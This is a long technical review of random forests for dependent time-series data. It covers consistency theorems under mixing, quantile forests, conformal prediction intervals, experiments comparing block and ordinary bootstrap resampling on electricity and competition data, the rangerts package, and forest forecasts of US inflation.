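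Longer blocks reduce this error but leave fewer blocks. The table gives the figures for 400 pairs from the autoregression with coefficient 0.8, one lag and normal errors. For long gaps in this series, the mixing coefficient is close to $1/\pi$ times the autocorrelation across the gap.

| Block length $m$ | Blocks kept | Mixing coefficient across the gap | Largest error in a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
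| 10 | 20 | 0.034 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.0037 | 0.037 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |

The bound is useless with blocks of 10. With blocks of 20, a probability calculated as if the blocks were independent is correct to within 0.04, but the calculation is based on only ten independent blocks. The proof applies the same argument to the skipped blocks and adds the two errors.

This construction is used only in the proof, not to resample the data. The forest is never trained on the independent copies, and a forecaster never chooses $m$. In a block bootstrap, blocks must be long to preserve the dependence inside them, whereas in the proof they must be long so that the skipped blocks separate the others. When mixing is exponential, $m$ can grow as slowly as a power of $\log N$, while the best bootstrap block length for estimating the variance of a mean grows like $N^{1/3}$.

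### Breiman's forest on mixing data

Goehry used the lemma to extend Scornet and colleagues' theorem for trees that stop growing early. The forest is the same as theirs. Each tree grows on $a_N$ single pairs drawn without replacement and has $t_N$ leaves.

The pairs may now be dependent, but they must be stationary, beta-mixing and ergodic. Ergodic means that time averages converge to expectations, which rules out the series whose level depends on a coin toss. The other assumptions are the same as in the independent case: independent uniform predictors, an additive regression function with continuous components, and independent normal errors.

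The forest is then mean-square consistent if some sequence of block lengths $m_N$ satisfies

$$\frac{t_N(\log a_N)^9\,m_N}{a_N}\to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{(\log a_N)^4\,a_N\,\beta_{m_N}}{m_N}\to 0 .$$

The first condition is Scornet and colleagues' condition with an extra factor $m_N$, because the sample size in the exponential inequality is now the number of blocks instead of the number of pairs. The second condition makes the error from using independent copies go to zero. For independent data, $\beta_m$ is zero, so $m_N$ can be 1 and the result reduces to the original theorem.

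The first condition also requires shallower trees when dependence is stronger. An average leaf holds $a_N/t_N$ pairs, and this number has to grow faster than the block length. If mixing is algebraic, with $\beta_m$ falling like $m^{-r}$, the block length has to grow like a power of $a_N$. Apart from logarithms, the number of leaves must then grow more slowly than $a_N^{r/(1+r)}$. When the subsample becomes four times as large, the number of leaves can almost quadruple for independent data, but it can only about triple for $r=5$ and double for $r=1$. Under exponential mixing, the limit is tighter than for independent data only by logarithmic factors.

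These limits are sufficient for convergence, but Goehry does not show that deeper trees fail to converge. The proof counts a whole block as one observation, even when its pairs fall in different leaves or have unrelated errors. The theorem therefore does not give a rule for choosing tree depth.

The assumption about the predictors is a greater limitation. Predictors must lie between 0 and 1, but normal errors make the outcome unbounded, so its past values cannot be used directly as lags. Replacing each lag by its rank solves this for a single lag. The assumptions then allow the autoregression with coefficient 0.8, if the regression function is flattened far from zero. With several lags, the assumptions require the lags to be independent of one another, which is true of few series worth forecasting. The theorem is therefore better suited to outside predictors than to a long lag vector.

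### What dependence does to the convergence rate

Goehry also obtained a rate for centred forests, the simplified kind that Biau analysed, with midpoint cuts on randomly chosen predictors. Suppose that only $S$ predictors matter, that the cuts concentrate on them, and that the regression function is Lipschitz continuous. Apart from terms that vanish in large samples, the bound on the mean squared error has the form

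$$c_1\,m\,t_N^{-0.75/(S\log 2)} \;+\; c_2\,\frac{t_N\,m^2}{N} \;+\; c_3\,\frac{N\beta_m}{m},$$

with constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. The first term is the error from treating the function as constant within a leaf, the second comes from noise, and the third is the cost of the independent copies.

With one relevant predictor, the exponent in the first term is $0.75/0.693=1.08$. For independent data, $m=1$ and the last term disappears. Setting $t_N^{-1.08}$ equal to $t_N/N$ gives about $N^{0.48}$ leaves and an error bound of order $N^{-0.52}$. For algebraic mixing with exponent $r=5$, the last term is of order $N m^{-6}$. The three terms balance when $m$ grows like $N^{0.20}$ and the number of leaves like $N^{0.38}$, and the bound shrinks only like $N^{-0.21}$.

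| Dependence | Leaves grow like | Error bound shrinks like | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $N^{0.48}$ | $N^{-0.52}$ | 3.8 times as much |
| Algebraic, $r=10$ | $N^{0.42}$ | $N^{-0.34}$ | 7.9 times |
| Algebraic, $r=5$ | $N^{0.38}$ | $N^{-0.21}$ | 26 times |
| Algebraic, $r=3$ | $N^{0.35}$ | $N^{-0.10}$ | about 940 times |

(The published constant $c_2$ is infinite for $S=1$, because it includes a gain from averaging that disappears when every cut falls on the same predictor. Leaving out that gain makes the constant finite and does not change the exponents.)

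The bound goes to zero only if $r$ exceeds $1+S\log 2/0.75$, which is 1.92 for one relevant predictor and 5.6 for five. Goehry gives 1.41 as the smallest value, apparently from using base-10 logarithms. Under exponential mixing, such as that of the autoregression, the bound has the same exponent as for independent data but also an extra factor. With one relevant predictor and ordinary exponential decay ($k=1$), this factor is $(\log N)^{1.52}$, or about 15 for 400 pairs.

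Much of this slowdown comes from the method of proof. Goehry bounds the number of pairs in a leaf from below by counting only one pair from each block. This understates the number by a factor of about $m$ and puts the factor $m$ into the first term, although dependence does not make the leaves wider. Truong showed that the errors of local polynomials can shrink as fast in a stationary series as they do for independent data, which is another reason to doubt that forests slow down this much.

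The proof also has a gap when the predictors are lags of the series. Like Scornet and colleagues' proof for fully grown trees, it needs the products of errors from different pairs to average to zero. This holds if the errors are independent of the whole sequence of predictors, as they could be when the predictor is the weather, but it does not hold in general for an autoregression.

### Forests on nonlinear autoregressions

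Davis and Nielsen assume a nonlinear autoregression with $p$ lags and derive the behaviour of the lag vectors from conditions on its function $f$ and on the errors. The function must be bounded. The errors must have a density that is positive almost everywhere, have tails that are not too heavy, and satisfy the ratio condition that excludes normal errors. Under these conditions, the series is stationary and exponentially mixing.

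Their first theorem concerns leaf averages. For a cell $A$, let $\bar Y_A$ be the average outcome of the training pairs in it. If every leaf contains at least $k$ pairs and $k/(\log T)^4\to\infty$, then there is a constant $C$ such that, for long enough series,

$$\sup_A\left|\,\bar Y_A-\mathbb E[Y\mid X\in A]\,\right|\le C\,\frac{(\log T)^2}{\sqrt k}$$

with probability at least $1-4/T$. Here $T$ is the length of the series, and $A$ ranges over all leaves with at least $k$ pairs that successive cuts could produce. The cuts may depend on the outcomes in any way, so the theorem doesn't require honest trees or an additive function.

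The proof follows Wager and Walther's for independent data. It approximates every possible leaf by a box from a finite collection, and the logarithm of the number of boxes grows only like $\log T$. Davis and Nielsen apply an existing exponential inequality for mixing series to the number of pairs in each box, instead of replacing blocks with copies.

Dependence weakens the result only slightly here. For a box with probability $P$, the events that two pairs fall in it have covariance at most $P$, and exponential mixing makes this covariance negligible once the time gap between the pairs exceeds a multiple of $\log T$. The variance of the number of pairs in the box is therefore at most about $\log T$ times its order for independent data. Since the bound already contains logarithms, the result is almost the same as Wager and Walther's.

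Accurate leaf averages don't make a forest consistent unless the leaves also shrink. The second theorem therefore assumes that $f$ is Lipschitz continuous, and adds rules for growing the trees:

- Every lag has at least some fixed positive probability of being the one used for a cut.
- Each cut leaves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of a cell's pairs on either side.
- Every leaf holds at least $k$ pairs, and the algorithm eventually cuts any cell with $M$ pairs or more, where $M\ge 2k$.

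After $d$ cuts, a cell holds at least $\alpha^d T$ pairs. Cutting continues until fewer than $M$ remain, so the path to any leaf has at least $\log(T/M)/\log(1/\alpha)$ cuts. If this number grows without limit, the leaves shrink in every direction. The forest is then pointwise consistent, meaning it converges in probability to $f(x)$ at every fixed $x$. It also converges at a random lag vector independent of the training data.

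The theorem requires $p$, the number of lags the forecaster uses, to be correct. Davis and Nielsen suggest that $p$ could grow with the sample size if the correct number is unknown, but they warn it would have to grow very slowly. In the theorem, every tree also uses the full series, without a bootstrap.

They acknowledge that the proof does not use the gain from averaging trees. Each tree is already consistent because its leaves contain more observations as the sample grows, so the forest is consistent too.

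### Simulations with very large leaves

Davis and Nielsen tested the theorem on four series with one lag and Laplace errors. One regression function was the flattened line $0.5x$. Two had smooth bumps or oscillations, and the fourth was V-shaped apart from a rounded bottom. They grew 500 trees on the full series, placed the candidate thresholds at random to make the trees differ, and set the minimum leaf size to

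$$k=\lfloor 0.04\,(\log T)^4\log\log T\rfloor .$$

| Length of series $T$ | Minimum leaf size $k$ | Most leaves a tree can have |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 92 | 4 |
| 1,600 | 236 | 6 |
| 6,400 | 512 | 12 |

These leaves are far larger than the five pairs that are usual in practice. Despite the large leaves and very noisy data, the plotted forests moved closer to the true functions as the series grew. For a function with two lags, the squared error over a grid of 289 points gave similar evidence.

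The theorem explains little of this success. With the chosen $k$, the factor $(\log T)^2/\sqrt k$ equals about $5/\sqrt{\log\log T}$, which is 3.7 at 400 values and 3.4 at 6,400. Halving it from 3.7 would take a series of about $10^{560}$ values. Averaging probably did much to smooth the curves at realistic lengths, because a single tree with at most six leaves can produce at most six different forecasts.

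Davis and Nielsen call their choice of $k$ "rather arbitrary". In a further test with 1,600 values, they compared leaf sizes of 40, 160 and 640 and found that the choice could affect accuracy substantially. The theorem restricts only how fast $k$ grows, so it cannot be used to choose a value for a particular series.

### Quantile forests

A forest can also estimate quantiles, such as the value that the next outcome has a 10% chance of falling below. It uses the same weights $\alpha_i(x)$ as an ordinary forecast, sorts the outcomes, and adds up their weights from the lowest outcome until the total reaches the chosen probability. In the two-tree example for the eight-value series, the outcomes −2, −1 and 0 had weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The estimated 10% quantile is therefore −2 and the median is 0, while the mean forecast was −0.5.

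Shiraishi and colleagues state a uniform consistency theorem for random forests on nonlinear autoregressions. The largest error over a bounded set of lag vectors goes to zero in probability, both for the forest of all possible trees and for a random selection of trees whose number grows without limit. They make Davis and Nielsen's assumptions about the series but use honest trees like Wager and Athey's, grown on subsamples of individual pairs, with leaves of fixed size.

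A theorem with fixed leaves would be valuable because its proof would have to use the averaging that Davis and Nielsen's proof ignores. However, the existing proof of such a theorem relies on the false claim that values more than $p$ steps apart are independent, so the result is not yet established.

The simulations by Shiraishi and colleagues had mixed results. They used 100 series of each kind, with 1,000 or 5,000 values per series. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated median when the errors were normally distributed.

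| Series | 1,000 values | 5,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded oscillating function, one lag | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Linear, two lags | 0.055 | 0.038 |
| Two regimes, two lags | 0.054 | 0.037 |
| Linear, five lags | 0.145 | 0.084 |

The theorem requires a bounded regression function. Only the first series has one, and it is the only series on which the error did not fall. With Laplace noise, which also satisfies the ratio condition, the error on this series went from 0.057 to 0.056.

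The likely cause is the subsample size. The theorem requires each tree's share of the data to shrink to zero, but the simulations gave each tree half the data at both lengths. With one lag and leaves of fixed size, the forest then averages roughly the same number of neighbouring outcomes however long the series is. With normal errors, the estimates of the 1% quantile were too high by 0.297 on average at both lengths, which fits this explanation because a small effective sample rarely contains such extreme outcomes.

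Following the theorem more closely would hardly have helped. With one lag and the balance setting used in the simulations, which left at least 5% of a cell's pairs on each side of a cut, the theorem requires the share to shrink more slowly than $T^{-0.017}$. Even at that rate, halving the share would take nearly $10^{18}$ times as much data.

Shiraishi and colleagues also compared the forest with a kernel method on new data, after training both on 1,000 values. The kernel method had the lower squared error in 16 of the 24 combinations of four series, two error distributions and three quantiles. The forest won all six comparisons on the series with two regimes, where the regression function jumps and smoothing across the jump makes estimates less accurate.

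They then estimated quantiles of daily returns on Japan's Nikkei index. With two lags, 2.2% of 489 test returns fell below the forest's estimated 2.5% quantile, compared with 1.2% for the kernel method. That is about 11 days for the forest and 6 for the kernel method, where 12 would be ideal, so the forest's advantage is based on very few observations. With five lags, the figures were 1.8% for the forest and 1.6% for the kernel method.

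Chen, Xiao and Yao use a quantile forest for a related task, estimating the effect of a policy or event on a single country, region or firm. The forest learns from pre-event data to predict that unit's outcome from the outcomes of unaffected units. The procedure then estimates the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of what the outcome would have been without the policy or event (Yan, Chen and Xiao, 2025, *Quantile control method*). If these are 1 and 3 and the actual outcome is 4, the 95% interval for the effect runs from 4 − 3 = 1 to 4 − 1 = 3.

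Shandong University's *Professor Chen Qiang's Co-authored Paper Published Online in Journal of Econometrics* (2024) describes the method as robust to autocorrelation and effective in small samples. Zhang and colleagues include the *Journal of Econometrics* paper in their short list of asymptotic studies of forests on dependent data, and note that its trees use no bootstrap.

### Prediction intervals around any forecaster

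A forecaster may care less about consistency than about how far a forecast is likely to miss. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2026) prove a guarantee of this kind for split conformal prediction. The method trains any forecasting model on the first part of the series and records the absolute errors of its forecasts on the remaining $n$ observations. A 90% interval then extends above and below each new forecast by approximately the 90% quantile of those errors.

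If the observations are exchangeable and the model uses no past values as inputs, the interval contains the new outcome with at least the intended probability. Time series are not exchangeable, yet the method often works well on them. Barber and Pananjady explain why by bounding the loss of coverage. For a stationary beta-mixing series, a model with $p$ lags and a target coverage of $1-\eta$, the loss is at most

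$$\min_{g,\,g'}\left\{\frac{g+\eta g'+p}{n-g'-p+1}+2\beta(g)+2\beta(g')\right\},$$

where $\beta(g)$ is the mixing coefficient when $g$ observations lie between past and future, and $g+g'$ is at most $n-2p$.

The numbers $g$ and $g'$ are again tools for the proof. Discarding $g$ of the recorded errors creates a gap between observations that would otherwise be close in time. This moves the quantile by at most $g$ ranks out of about $n$, which lowers coverage by roughly $g/n$. Similarly, $g'$ is the number of errors discarded just after the training period, because the fitted model still depends on nearby observations.

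For the autoregression with coefficient 0.8, one lag and a 90% target, the formula guarantees coverage of at least 83% with 400 recorded errors and 89% with 4,000. With 400 errors, the best choice is about $g=17$ and $g'=25$. An earlier bound by Oliveira and colleagues, based on standard techniques for dependent data, has a term of order $\sqrt{g/n}$ where this formula has $g/n$. For $g=17$ and $n=400$, $\sqrt{g/n}$ is about 0.21 and $g/n$ is about 0.04.

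Barber and Pananjady also show that the bound cannot improve by more than a constant factor without further assumptions. For a model fixed in advance that uses no lags, they construct stationary series on which the loss is at least $(1-\eta)/4$ times the corresponding bound. *Leave a Window Out*, a May 2026 paper, also studies a fixed batch of dependent data. It modifies the jackknife, which refits a model with observations left out, instead of splitting the series once.

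The guarantee does not depend on how the model works, so it covers a forest grown on block bootstrap samples as long as training does not use the later observations. It does not ensure that the forest is accurate, since a model that always forecast zero would have the same guarantee, but with wider intervals. Coverage is also an average over possible series, so the intervals may be too narrow in unusual conditions.

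### Is there a theorem for block-bootstrapped forests?

No known theorem proves that a forest is consistent when its trees are grown on block bootstrap samples. Zhang and colleagues mention the block bootstrap forest as a method but cite no consistency result for it. Their list of theorems for time series omits Goehry's, but Goehry's paper mentions block resampling only in its conclusion, as an idea for a future variant. Zhang and colleagues' own theorem is for independent random weights.

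More has been proved about the ordinary bootstrap for independent data. In *Random forest estimation of conditional distribution functions*, Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps prove almost sure consistency with the bootstrap included. Bladt and Lemvig's theorem for honest trees also includes the bootstrap, but it requires exchangeable weights, which block sampling does not produce.

Davis and Nielsen's theorem covers a modified forest that uses block bootstrap samples to choose the cuts but computes the leaf averages from the full series, provided the limits on leaf size and balance hold for the full series. Their framework allows the cuts to depend on the data and on added randomness in any way that respects its rules. Standard forests differ because they also compute the leaf averages from the resample.

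For leaves that grow, the missing step does not look especially hard. In a fixed leaf, block resampling increases the variance of the leaf average across resamples by at most a factor of about $l$, the block length, compared with the ordinary bootstrap. The resampled average therefore approaches the original one if the number of pairs in the leaf grows faster than $l$. A full proof would need this argument to hold for all possible leaves at once, which would probably add logarithmic factors to the required leaf size.

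The earlier counterexample with fully grown trees and one predictor rules out a general consistency theorem for trees with small leaves of fixed size. A proof for such trees would have to use smaller resamples or rely on several predictors to spread the weight over more pairs.

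## Experiments comparing block and ordinary resampling

No theorem shows that block resampling makes a forest more accurate, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Its effect can be measured by growing two forests on the same pairs with the same settings and changing only the resampling. Goehry and colleagues did this for one building, for French national demand and for several thousand series from forecasting competitions. Most other studies that use blocks compare a block forest with different kinds of models, so they can't isolate the effect of the blocks.

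### One building in December

The building is the college laboratory from the earlier examples, one of 507 in a public collection of electricity meters. Goehry and colleagues trained the forests on hourly loads from January to October 2015, used November to choose the settings and tested the forests on December. The inputs were the loads 24 and 168 hours earlier, the temperature at the target hour, the hour of the day and of the month, the day of the week and of the year, and whether the building was open as usual, on a break or on holiday. In practice, a forecaster would also have to predict the temperature.

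The experiments compared the ordinary bootstrap with non-overlapping, moving and circular blocks of 6 to 90 hours, in steps of 6. The trees considered two random predictors at each split. This number worked best for the ordinary forest in November, so the choice did not favour blocks. Each block scheme used the block length with the lowest November error. All other settings stayed at the software's defaults. Accuracy was measured by root mean squared error (RMSE), and everything was repeated 50 times.

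All three block schemes beat the ordinary forest in December, and the best lowered the average RMSE by 11%. The plotted errors for all schemes and runs lie between about 18 and 22, while a naive forecast that repeats the load from 24 hours earlier has an error of 19.43. For an 11% reduction to end within that range, the ordinary forest's average error must have been above 20, which is worse than the naive forecast. The best block forest either matched the naive forecast or modestly beat it.

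The use of the day of the year as a predictor may partly explain the gain from block resampling. Training ended on October 31, so any cut on this predictor puts every December hour in the same cell as the last days of October. Under ordinary resampling, practically every tree's sample includes some hours from each of those days, whereas with circular blocks of 24 hours, about 14% of the samples contain no hours from a given day, so the forest depends less on any one day. If this explains the gain, leaving out the day of the year might have helped as much as using blocks.

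The 50 runs repeat the random draws on the same data. Their spread measures the randomness in growing the forest, which more trees would reduce, not how the comparison would vary across months or buildings. Even within December, the 744 hourly errors are far from independent. If the difference between two forests' squared errors had an autocorrelation of 0.95 from one hour to the next, 744 differences would estimate the average difference only as precisely as 20 independent ones.

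*Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) describes a better way to judge such a comparison. The method treats the errors as a time series and draws blocks from them to estimate the uncertainty, assuming that the series and its forecasts are stationary. Here the blocks would come from December's errors, and the forests would not change. Anyone could also repeat the experiment on the other 506 buildings.

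### The shuffling test

Goehry and colleagues used the shuffling test mentioned earlier to check that the gain came from the order of the data. On the shuffled data, block and ordinary forests performed similarly at every block length, whether the trees considered one predictor or all eight at each split. This rules out causes unrelated to time, such as a difference in the number of rows drawn.

The test does not show why keeping neighbouring observations together helps. The trees may have been more varied, or the forest may have averaged over more days. Larger leaves or smaller subsamples would also make an ordinary forest average over more days, but the experiment left both at their defaults. It tuned the block length for the block forests but made no comparable adjustment to the ordinary forest.

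The settings came from the November data, so better out-of-bag tuning cannot explain the result. Blocks might also improve tuning for a forecaster who tunes a forest on its out-of-bag error, but this experiment does not measure that benefit.

### French demand in April and October

In the French experiment, Goehry and colleagues forecast each day's national electricity demand at noon, again 24 hours ahead. They trained on 2015 and tested on April and October 2016. The predictors were the same as in the laboratory experiment, except for the two that record the hour, which were left out.

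Forests using moving or circular blocks of 7, 14 and 21 days all beat the ordinary forest in both months, most clearly in April with 14- and 21-day blocks. Across all schemes and runs, the plotted RMSE ranges from roughly 1,800 to 2,000 in April and from 1,500 to 1,650 in October, so the average gain was probably less than 10%.

The consistency is encouraging, but the two months contain only 61 test days. Demand is also hard to predict in April and October, which fall between the summer and winter seasons, and Goehry and colleagues had already noticed in other experiments that blocks work best in difficult periods. The results are therefore a poor guide to the gain over a whole year. The test was stricter in another respect, because the trees considered three predictors at each split, the number least favourable to blocks.

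### Six thousand competition series

The widest comparison used monthly and quarterly series from two forecasting competitions, 2,184 from M3 and 4,151 from M4. The only predictors were the date and the month or quarter. For each series, Goehry and colleagues set the block length to the largest lag at which the autocorrelation exceeded a threshold. The table gives the share of series on which the block forest had the lower mean absolute percentage error.

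| Autocorrelation threshold | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.1% | 48.8% |
| 0.6 | 56.7% | 49.6% |
| 0.7 | 58.9% | 50.5% |
| 0.8 | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| 0.9 | 57.2% | 51.5% |

Block resampling won clearly more often than it lost on M3, but on M4 the two methods won about equally often. If they were equally good and the series independent, the share of wins would fall between 48.5% and 51.5% about 95% of the time. This share also ignores the size of each win. On the monthly series, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, confirmed that moving blocks improved RMSE, but with thousands of series such a test can detect an improvement too small to matter to a forecaster.

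Goehry and colleagues conclude that higher thresholds generally work better. The M4 results fit this conclusion, but on M3 the best threshold was 0.7. A higher threshold usually means shorter blocks. In the autoregression with coefficient 0.8, for example, a threshold of 0.5 gives blocks of length three, and 0.7 gives blocks of length one, which is the ordinary bootstrap. On M4, then, the block forest did relatively better as its blocks became shorter and it became more like the ordinary forest.

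Using the date as a predictor creates another difficulty. Every future date lies beyond the training data, so the trees forecast mainly from the most recent values, which moving blocks seldom include. In a series of 100 months, the newest month appears in about 63% of ordinary resamples but only about 9% of those made from moving blocks of 12. The block forest therefore relies more on older values, which should help when the latest values are unusually noisy and hurt when the series has a trend. The experiment tests the effect of this greater reliance on older values as much as the value of preserving dependence.

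### Choosing the block length

In the laboratory data, the error fell as block length increased to about 24 hours, then rose for longer blocks. Block resampling gave a lower error than the ordinary forest over a wide range of lengths, but a poorly chosen length could raise the error by much more than the 11% improvement. At the worst length, the plotted RMSE reaches nearly 30, compared with at most about 22 for the ordinary forest.

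Goehry and colleagues suggest using blocks one, two or three times as long as the shortest seasonal period in the data. They reason that a block should preserve the dependence inside it and be roughly independent of other blocks. This rule gives blocks of 24 to 72 hours for the laboratory and 7 to 21 days for French demand.

There is little evidence for a specifically seasonal rule. The common shortcut $l = n^{1/3}$, which ignores seasons, gives block lengths of about 19 hours and 7 days on the same two data sets. Only the better results for 14 and 21 days in April favour the seasonal rule. Goehry and colleagues also derived the rule from these experiments and then used autocorrelation thresholds for the competition series, so they never tested it on new data.

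*Random forest for dependant data*, an earlier simulation from the same project, seems at first to support blocks that match a cycle. *Random forest for dependant data* (2019) generates the series

$$Y_t = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi t}{40}\right) + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi t}{20}\right) + \varepsilon_t$$

and gives the forest only the position in the 20-step cycle. The forest trains on the first 100 values and forecasts the next 100. Moving blocks of about 20 steps gave the lowest error, at two different noise levels. The explanation offered is that 20 is the period of the ordinary forest's residuals.

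But the forest already knows the 20-step cycle. The cycle it lacks, and which therefore remains in the residuals, has a period of 40. A simpler explanation lies in the ends of the series. At any given position in the 20-step cycle, the missing term changes sign each time round. Over the five training cycles it equals

$$c,\; -c,\; c,\; -c,\; c,$$

where $c$ depends on the position. An ordinary forest averages these to about $c/5$. In the test period the signs are reversed and the average is $-c/5$, so the leftover term pushes the forecasts the wrong way.

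Moving blocks of 20 draw the first and last cycles only about half as often as the middle ones. Each block contains every position in the cycle exactly once, so the average is easy to calculate, and the leftover term shrinks from $c/5$ to $c/81$. Circular blocks draw all five cycles equally often, so the term stays at $c/5$. Moving blocks succeed here at least partly because they undersample the ends of a short series that happened to contain two and a half cycles. With a different training length, the same undersampling could make the forecasts worse.

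### Importance measured in blocks

Ordinary permutation importance and the block version of Goehry and colleagues, described earlier, follow the same formula. For predictor $j$ and a forest of $B$ trees, the importance is

$$\mathrm{VI}_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\tilde e_{b,j} - e_b\right),$$

where $e_b$ is the out-of-bag error of tree $b$ and $\tilde e_{b,j}$ is its error after shuffling predictor $j$, either in single values or in runs of $l$ values.

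For the laboratory, the choice between block and ordinary importance made little difference with moving blocks of 24 hours. The only marked difference was that the hour of the day had zero importance with non-overlapping blocks. The comparison therefore reveals a fault in one combination of methods, but it doesn't show that block importance ranks predictors better. Testing that would require simulated data, in which the analyst knows which predictors matter.

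### The rangerts package

These experiments use rangerts, an extension of the R package ranger. Goehry's *Rangerts, a ranger package for time series* lists four additional settings.

| Setting | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `bootstrap.ts` | The resampling scheme: non-overlapping, moving, circular, stationary or seasonal | None, which gives the ordinary bootstrap |
| `block.size` | The number of rows in a block, or the average number in the stationary scheme | 10 |
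| `by.end` | Whether to build blocks from the end of the series backwards | Yes |
| `period` | The number of rows in a season, for the seasonal scheme only | Chosen by the user |

The package builds a block forest only if the user specifies a block resampling scheme. The user also has to supply the lagged values as columns and keep the rows in time order, because the software treats neighbouring rows as consecutive in time. The default block length of 10 rows has no special meaning for hourly, weekly or monthly data.

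Goehry calls the block length the key setting to tune. For weekly data, the advice is to try blocks of 4 or 5 rows (about a month) or 52 rows (a year), and perhaps smaller values. To narrow the choice, a user can first grow an ordinary forest and check how long the autocorrelation in its residuals lasts. This residual check agrees with the theory better than the seasonal rule does, because blocks affect the averages in small leaves mainly when the errors are correlated. Even when a series is strongly seasonal, its errors can be uncorrelated if the predictors fully explain the pattern.

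The package's example forecasts weekly electricity consumption in France, using 679 training weeks and blocks of 52 weeks. On average, each tree trains on about 430 different weeks with the ordinary bootstrap or moving blocks, 438 with circular blocks, 439 with non-overlapping blocks and 447 with the stationary bootstrap. Even year-long blocks barely change how much of the data each tree uses, as the earlier calculation for out-of-bag pairs implies.

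Martínez and Frías recommend bagging and random forests for automatic forecasting partly because they tend to perform well without tuning. A block forest loses some of that convenience because its block length needs tuning, and the laboratory results suggest that an unsuitable length can make it much worse than the default. Users must also maintain a modified copy of the parent package, which does not receive updates automatically. The parent package reached version 0.18.0 in January 2026, according to *A Fast Implementation of Random Forests* (2026).

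### US inflation

The best-known success of random forests in economic forecasting is often associated with block resampling. In *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021) found that a random forest forecast US inflation better than many alternatives. In the article's 2019 working paper, the target is monthly consumer price inflation from January 1990 to December 2015 (312 months). The 508 predictors are four lags each of 122 economic variables, four summary factors and inflation itself.

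The researchers use a separate forest to make direct forecasts at each horizon from 1 to 12 months, and refit it every month on a moving window of roughly 350 months for forecasts in the 1990s and 480 for later ones. They add up the monthly forecasts to predict inflation over the next 3, 6 or 12 months. The table shows the RMSE of several methods divided by that of a random-walk forecast, which assumes that inflation will repeat its latest value.

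| Method | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead | Total over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.22 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Linear regressions on predictors chosen by trees | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Forest on predictors chosen by a linear method | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
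| Boosted trees | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Ridge regression is a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero, and boosting grows trees in sequence so that each corrects the ones before it. The fourth and fifth rows test whether the forest's advantage comes from its choice of predictors or from the flexible shape of its trees. Linear regressions on the predictors that trees choose do as well as the forest only one month ahead. A forest restricted to predictors chosen by a linear method comes close to the full forest at most horizons. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that both the choice of predictors and the flexibility of the trees matter.

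Medeiros and colleagues did not test the effect of the resampling separately. They give no block length and grow no second forest with ordinary resampling. They write that they use a block bootstrap because the data are time series, and a later survey by Masini and colleagues, which Medeiros co-wrote, gives the same brief justification. There is also some doubt about whether the forests used blocks at all, because Medeiros and colleagues estimated them with the randomForest package, whose own bootstrap draws single rows and has no setting for blocks. Unless they drew the blocks outside the package, their results are for the ordinary bootstrap.

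Either way, the study supports using a forest for inflation. The forest beat all three simple benchmarks at the 10% significance level at every horizon, in tests that allow for autocorrelated errors. Averaged over all horizons, its relative RMSE was 0.73, compared with 0.76 for ridge regression, a lead of about 4%. If blocks had as large an effect as in the electricity experiments, they could enlarge that lead considerably or eliminate it, so finding out whether they help requires fitting a second forest. Inflation would be a good series for this comparison because the errors of forecasts several months ahead overlap, so using blocks can make more difference.

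### A macroeconomic forest

Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, uses trees for a different purpose. The forecaster starts from a linear equation, and the forest lets its coefficients change with economic conditions. With one lag, for instance, the equation could be

$$Y_{t+1} = a(Z_t) + b(Z_t)\,Y_t + U_{t+1},$$

where $Z_t$ contains variables that describe the state of the economy and the forest estimates the functions $a$ and $b$.

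This flexibility could explain part of any gain over a standard forest. If a leaf contains recession months in which inflation is falling steadily, its linear equation can continue the fall below any past value, which an average of past outcomes cannot do. To separate this ability from any effect of resampling, a forecaster would have to keep the equation and the conditioning variables the same and change only how the algorithm draws the rows.

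### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent applications of block forests provide little evidence about the effect of block resampling. *The Impact of Climatic Factors on Respiratory Pharmaceutical Demand* used rangerts to forecast weekly sales of prescription respiratory drugs in Greece, training on 338 weeks and testing on the last 52. The block forest did best on the measures of relative error, and an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, did best on most of the other measures. The study included no ordinary forest. One of its benchmarks, Prophet, used only past sales, while the forest also had climate data, so differences in their accuracy may reflect the extra predictors as well as the method.

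The same study shows that results from a single test period are weak evidence of which method is better. Average demand shifted abruptly in April 2020 and September 2021, around the start and end of pandemic restrictions. A method could do well in the final year because it happened to give the right weight to the months after the second shift.

Beck and Wolf (2026) return to inflation in *Forecasting inflation with the hedged random forest*, using a forest that weights its trees unequally. This changes how the forest combines its trees, so a gain over the standard forest would not be evidence for drawing blocks. *Opening the Black Box*, the Singapore study that chose the ordinary bootstrap, suggests testing blocks where autocorrelation is strong or the economy often changes course. It also notes that many entrants in M5, a later forecasting competition, did well with simpler methods that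 resample single observations.

Block forests have become a benchmark for newer methods. *AR-Sieve Bootstrap for the Random Forest and a simulation-based comparison with rangerts* (2024) compares them with a forest whose trees are trained on series simulated from a fitted autoregression.

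## Other ways to build forests for dependent series

Three newer methods are also based on the view that the ordinary bootstrap is unsuitable for a time series. Sieve-bootstrap forests grow each tree on a simulated series. Generalised least squares forests change the cuts and leaf values to allow for correlated errors. Random-weight forests use the full series for every tree and give each pair a random weight.

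### Trees grown on simulated series

Fokam, Jentsch and colleagues (2024), in *AR-Sieve Bootstrap for the Random Forest and a simulation-based comparison*, train the trees on series generated by the autoregressive sieve bootstrap. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit a linear autoregression to the series, choosing its order $p$ by Akaike's information criterion, which penalises extra coefficients.
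2. Compute the residuals and subtract their mean.
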